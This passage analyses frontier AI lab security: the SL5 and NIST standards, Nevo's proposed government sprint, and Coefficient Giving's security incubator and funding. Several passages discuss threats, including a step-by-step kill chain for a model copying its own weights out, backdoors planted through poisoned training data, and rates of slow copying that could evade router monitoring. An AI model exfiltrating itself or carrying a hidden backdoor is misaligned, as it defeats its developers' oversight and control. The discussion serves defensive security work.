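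RAND said in 2024 that its lists of measures were not meant as a formal standard, so an SL3 standard would go beyond its original report. It might also be useful sooner than the SL5 standard, since Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The agenda gives only the title of Aguirre's talk, not what the standard requires or whether any company follows it.

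NIST held the workshop as part of its effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres, which the US government's AI Action Plan had called for. Including the two talks shows that the agency wanted to hear the proposals, but it doesn't make either of them a NIST standard. Writing an overlay on NIST's catalogue doesn't require the agency's approval.

NIST opened its own draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), for public comment on 27 July. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They list threats including model theft, insiders and tampered chips, and recommend measures such as better logging, human approval for critical actions and confidential computing. They say AI data centres still lack established security standards and hope to lay the groundwork for some.

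The draft is much less demanding than the SL5 standard. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff vetting and most of the supply chain to other work. Guo and Tomlinson mention that Microsoft links distant data centres to train models together, and they treat those links as a risk to manage, whereas the SL5 standard would ban such links between weight enclaves. The draft cites neither the SL5 standard nor RAND's report. Comments closed on 25 September, and even the final version would be voluntary for private companies.

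No AI company has publicly promised to meet the SL5 standard. Anthropic and OpenAI employees helped with it, but neither company's policy commits to it. The closest thing to adoption is a plan, described by MATS, to build a prototype SL5 data centre with unnamed leading AI companies. A prototype would be much better evidence of adoption than a conference talk, but a company could help build one and never move its own work there.

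### Nevo's case for a national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, doesn't expect companies to reach SL5 on their own. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, he argues that companies bear only part of the harm from poor security. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Like Ladish, he expects competition to discourage heavy spending on security.

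He wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that it works as intended. Other agencies would share protective hardware techniques with chip makers and help companies screen their staff. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems, using secret software flaws and physical break-ins. These attacks could go well beyond what a company's hired testers may legally do.

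Nevo also wants the government to build small, highly secure data centres that run finished models but do not train them. Engineers could test SL5 equipment there, and a company could move a model in if it discovered after training that the model was dangerous. Full-scale centres would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, much as the US national laboratories are.

Nevo puts the cost of the full-scale centres at tens of billions of dollars. That is modest compared with what companies are investing in AI, but many times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on all of AI safety in 2026. A foundation can pay for a standard, a training course or perhaps part of a prototype, but then has to persuade a government or a company to pay for construction. Nevo's estimate leaves out the cost of slower research, which might matter more to a company than the construction bill.

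Starting with small pilots is a good answer to uncertainty about cost, because the government could stop if they failed, but the answer to concerns about delay is weaker. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article about a possible government AI project, critics pointed out that background checks can take months or years and that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. The policy researcher Dean Ball expected that engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

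Nevo replied that most staff don't need direct access to a leading model's weights, so SL5's strictest rules would affect only small groups. That is a fair description of a standard that protects only weights, but the Task Force's draft also protects research secrets and puts the whole development network in Red Zones, so it would affect many more people. Thiergart shares some of the critics' worries. She thinks government clearances are too slow for AI companies, that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much and that few engineers would move to the desert.

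Her group's private vetting system could be quicker, but it would be less reliable. A company can't search government intelligence files for an applicant's links to foreign spies, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and her co-authors accept that companies may need government help to vet people well enough. The government also has encryption devices certified to a higher standard than those companies can normally buy. Under the current draft, a company's own security chief or site manager would certify its Red Zones, and the Task Force is unsure how much that certification would be worth.

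Chips are a harder problem because a new design takes time to develop, even with money and government approval. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory, and the company's security claims exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Companies could reduce that risk without a new chip by running only bundles of operations that engineers have checked together, but this would make their software more complicated. RAND's August 2026 design relies on proven technologies, but it is only for running finished models. The Task Force wants to protect training too, and it doesn't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

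Nevo stresses that developing the tools for SL5 would not itself slow AI down, since nobody would have to use them immediately. But the competition that discourages companies from building strong security would also discourage them from using it. He leaves open whether the government should require SL5, reward it or let companies choose. Thiergart has suggested cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a high security level. Such rewards could help pay for a secure data centre, but a company that believed it was months away from automating AI research might lose far more from a delay than it could save on power.

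## Coefficient Giving's incubator for AI security projects

In December 2025 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, complained that funders rarely received promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Posting as lukeprog, he wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most activities that would help the world handle transformative AI had no significant project devoted to them. His examples included security software that would let a company develop and run a leading model almost entirely within confidential computing, and software that would help routers detect and block attempts to copy weights out of a company.

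Muehlhauser wanted more "active grantmaking", his term for finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. Coefficient Giving was hiring recruiters for this search and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. The next month it closed its open call for AI governance proposals. That call had been a poor way to start security organisations anyway, because Coefficient Giving generally discouraged applicants from proposing new organisations with broad aims.

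### The two missing tools

Confidential computing, which RAND's experts had also recommended, protects data even while a processor is working on it. The company can have the hardware produce a signed record of the program it is running and release the decryption key only if the record matches an approved version.

Muehlhauser asked for nearly the whole workflow to be covered because a model passes through many systems. Engineers train it on thousands of chips, save copies during training, adjust it, test it and load it onto the machines that serve customers. If the testing system is outside the protected environment, a thief can take the weights from there. Covering every stage is hard, partly because engineers often find faults by inspecting a program's memory, which confidential computing is designed to prevent.

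An ordinary router uses only the destination address to pass data between networks, so it would forward stolen model weights like any other data. Inspecting the contents wouldn't help much, because a thief can encrypt them. Better software could compare how much data each machine sends with how much it should send. On a connection of ten gigabits a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy, and such a burst would stand out. A thief who spread the copying over 90 days would need only about 260 kilobytes a second, roughly the amount of text that 1,300 copies of a model produce at 50 tokens a second each. To detect that theft, the router would need data on how much text customers were actually receiving.

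Neither idea was new. Muehlhauser acknowledged that people were already working on some of the gaps he listed, but he wanted larger and more sophisticated efforts.

### Paying people to look for a project

By the spring of 2026 Coefficient Giving had launched the Navigators Incubator, which pays people before they have a project to propose. Individuals and teams of up to three may apply. Coefficient Giving aims to match their current salaries, up to an unpublished cap that it calls generous. Funding lasts six months to two years, and Coefficient Giving expects most participants to need about a year. It also covers research costs such as computing power and helps people move to a city where others do similar work. Participants may work remotely if they travel for about a week each quarter.

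Each participant studies a problem and develops a plan, ideally for an organisation that could grow to $10 million or more. Ten million dollars is about 15 times the combined value of the four published grants for lab security. A place in the incubator does not guarantee a grant. Coefficient Giving would also welcome participants starting a team inside an existing organisation or founding a company, and it promises to help those without a viable project find another job.

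Matching salaries partly removes the obstacle that made the 2018 search for a security expert fail, at least for people who earn less than the cap. The programme also departs from the 2019 advice that people worried about catastrophe should learn security. Coefficient Giving is looking for people who have done security work for national security agencies, AI companies, large cloud providers or chip makers, or who have researched attacks on machine learning. It treats deep thinking about existential risk as only a "nice to have" because, it says, most people working on catastrophic AI risk "don't have the necessary infosecurity experience".

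In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced work on AI infrastructure security problems with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time. She called her investigation relatively shallow and said the views were her own. Her estimate must leave out most of the engineers who guard model weights every day, since Anthropic's security team alone had a few dozen people in early 2024. It is therefore better evidence of a shortage of people preparing for future threats than of a shortage of people protecting AI companies.

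Chaver also identified a gap between research and use. Think tanks such as RAND could describe the protection companies needed, and companies' own engineers dealt with urgent problems, but there was often no organisation that could turn the think tanks' proposals into working equipment. The incubator could help fill that gap if its participants build things instead of writing more reports.

### Theft, tampering and verification

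Coefficient Giving published six problems for the first cohort. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* describes them, starting with the theft of AI models. A terrorist might use a stolen model to make a biological weapon, or a government might use one for war and surveillance and become impossible to remove from power. A thief who doesn't take adequate precautions might also lose control of a model that can improve itself. A model might also copy itself out of the systems it runs on.

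One suggested project is to map the "kill chains" for this last case at a company that has reached SL3 or SL4. A kill chain is the sequence of steps an attack needs. A model that writes code for its developer might have to obtain an engineer's login, reach the servers that hold its weights, get the weights past the limits on outgoing data, and find computers elsewhere to run on. The attack fails if any step fails, so a defender who knows the sequence can concentrate on the step that is easiest to block. Another suggestion is to design new network security protocols for the servers that answer customers' questions, which companies can't fully isolate.

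Even if American companies protected their model weights perfectly, other models would still be available. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a companion piece written for the programme's launch, notes that most of the leading Chinese models its author knows of have freely available weights.

Tampering is harder to notice than theft because the altered model may work normally for years. An employee with access to training could add a backdoor that responds to a password, then wait until armies or power companies depend on the model. An outsider could try to add one by publishing poisoned text for the company to collect for training. A model with a backdoor might write insecure code only when someone uses it in a particular country. According to *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, public Twitter data has already been enough to create a backdoor that removed a model's safeguards.

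The suggested projects include attacking companies' data filters to see what gets through, and identifying the traces that poisoned data leaves so that investigators can recognise them. A government that orders a company to install the backdoor is harder to defend against. Staff vetting and locked rooms would not help, because the company itself would be carrying out the attack. Participants would have to consider whether a security measure gives too much power to the people who control it.

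Compute verification means checking what large groups of AI chips are doing, for example to confirm that a government is keeping to an agreed limit on model size. Training one large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while chips running a finished model for customers can work in much smaller groups. A device in the data centre that measures traffic between chips might therefore help inspectors detect undeclared training. Other proposals use power sensors or mechanisms built into the chips.

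The owner of the data centre is a defender when the aim is to prevent theft, but may be the attacker when the aim is verification. The inspectors' equipment would have to withstand a government that wanted to cheat, which could take it apart in its own building with good engineers and plenty of time. Inspectors would also have to worry about undeclared chips, or "dark compute". One suggested project is to estimate what it would cost to hide a large number of them.

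The other three problems are the safety of models that AI companies are not serving themselves, protocols for using compromised AI, and detecting and responding to rogue deployments.

### After the launch

Coefficient Giving did not announce a Navigators cohort on its blog from September to November 2026, and no grant to a participant is on record. It is too early, then, to judge the programme by its projects. Participants studying how to break into AI companies may also prefer not to be named.

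Security founders gained a second route in September, when Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind to people with ideas for any ambitious AI safety organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists grants of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and potentially more than $200 million for proven teams. Coefficient Giving says it is particularly interested in several kinds of experience, including building security-critical systems. Unlike the first Navigators cohort, Tailwind reserves nothing for security, so security engineers again compete with all other applicants.

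### Would companies pay anyway?

AI companies can afford to protect their own property. Thiergart said that a company whose weights leak gives away "very, very expensive IP for free". Investors are also backing businesses that sell security to AI companies, such as the start-up Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report.

Seldon Labs, which invests in new AI security and assurance companies and helps them find customers, reported that the companies in its first group had together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with AI companies including xAI and Anthropic. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened without Seldon, its co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 of direct investment and with one company's successful funding round; the rest might have happened anyway. Seldon itself had received $53,000 from the Survival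 and Flourishing Fund, so charity still played some part in this market. Seldon also warned that some of its companies might drift away from the problems that matter most for safety.

Coefficient Giving replies that it prioritizes projects that other sources of funding, "including the market", are likely to neglect. The problems on its list differ in how likely that neglect is. In the table below, the numbers of people are Chaver's rough estimates, and the last column is a judgement based on who would bear the harm.

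| Problem | People who had worked on it | Would an AI company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and methods | 30–40 | Yes, to stop criminals and rivals; less readily to stop the strongest states |
| Tampering | 30–50 | Yes, if customers would notice; less readily for a backdoor meant for a future war |
| Models that AI companies don't serve | 2–10 | Rarely, because it no longer controls the copy or earns money from it |
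| Compute verification | 20–30 | Mainly if a law, a treaty or a customer requires it |
| Using compromised AI | 5–15 | Yes, to protect its own work, unless the precautions slow research too much |
| Rogue deployments | 1–5 | Yes, on its own network; rarely elsewhere |

The case for donor funding is strongest for verification. Companies have little reason to buy equipment meant to let others check on them, and no company can create an international agreement alone. But private funding may follow once charities and governments have developed an idea. Chaver gives the example of location verification for AI chips, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was the first to promote publicly. The idea later appeared in the US government's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

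Tampering with AI models is partly a public concern and partly a private one, and governments could also fund work on it. IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends voluntary NIST frameworks for protecting models throughout their development, and new government research programmes on detecting altered models and securing AI infrastructure. A donor might fund early experiments to persuade an agency to start such a programme, but an agency with a defence budget needs donations less than a small research group does.

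Charitable funding is harder to justify for the two tools in Muehlhauser's post, because an AI company would clearly benefit from a router that stopped thieves, and chip makers already sell confidential computing. One argument for charity is that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a supplier might not find enough customers to recover the cost of specialised software. A donor could fund the work once and make the result available to all of them, so that each company wouldn't have to pay to build its own.

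Another argument is that companies may not want the strongest protection until it is too late to develop it. They tend to buy protection against threats they face now, and Chaver warns that what they currently demand can fall far short of SL5. This argument supports paying for prototypes more than it supports paying for any company's routine security.

Funding suppliers so that their tools are free doesn't solve the problem of adoption, because tools that are hard to work with still slow research. Chaver therefore thinks much depends on whether AI companies can easily adopt what outside organisations build. Founders who ignore this could produce excellent equipment that nobody installs, which is why the funder's list also includes plans to get higher standards adopted.

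Chaver acknowledges more basic objections to the whole area. A superintelligent AI might evade any security measure, in which case the money would be better spent on alignment. Stronger security might also concentrate power in the companies or governments that control the best models, or tempt a rival that can't steal a model to attack first. She considers these objections reasonable, but argues that security techniques are well developed and would still be useful if researchers failed to solve alignment before AI became dangerous.

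### Who can judge the proposals?

Chaver has more relevant technical experience than most foundation staff. According to her Coefficient Giving biography, *Abbey Chaver*, she joined in September 2025 after managing technical products at several start-ups, where she worked on models that catch fraud and prompt injection (hidden instructions that trick an AI system). She studied computer science, statistics and operations research. This background is useful for judging founders and machine learning security, but the biography does not mention experience protecting a company from a hostile state.

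In 2026 Coefficient Giving tried to hire a grantmaker devoted to AI information security. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* advertised the job, which covered protecting model weights, research secrets, training data and computing resources, and giving outside evaluators secure access. Salaries across the hiring round started at $151,800 and reached $319,500 for the most senior grantmakers. These salaries were much higher than the one offered for the security post in biosecurity in 2023, but well below the seven-figure offers that some experts could get in 2018.

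In the advertisement, the funder also listed five examples of its earlier security work. Its grants had supported the RAND centre that wrote the 2024 report on model weights, and Heron, which advises people on security careers. The other three examples were hacking benchmarks, including Cybench. Lab security was therefore only one part of the portfolio the new grantmaker would inherit.

Coefficient Giving said its grantmaking roles did not require technical expertise. It wanted its China specialist to speak fluent Mandarin and have a strong background in Chinese affairs. It set no comparable requirement for the security specialist, though Muehlhauser expected several years of experience. Since the hiring round ended, Coefficient Giving has named a new head of its AI policy work in Washington but has not publicly identified a security specialist.

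The gap matters more now that the funder makes decisions faster. Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Two people who have never defended a network could therefore approve a large security project. They can ask for help, and participants in the incubator will have advisers who know their subject. Coefficient Giving has not said who those advisers are, or whether they can block a grant they think is a mistake.
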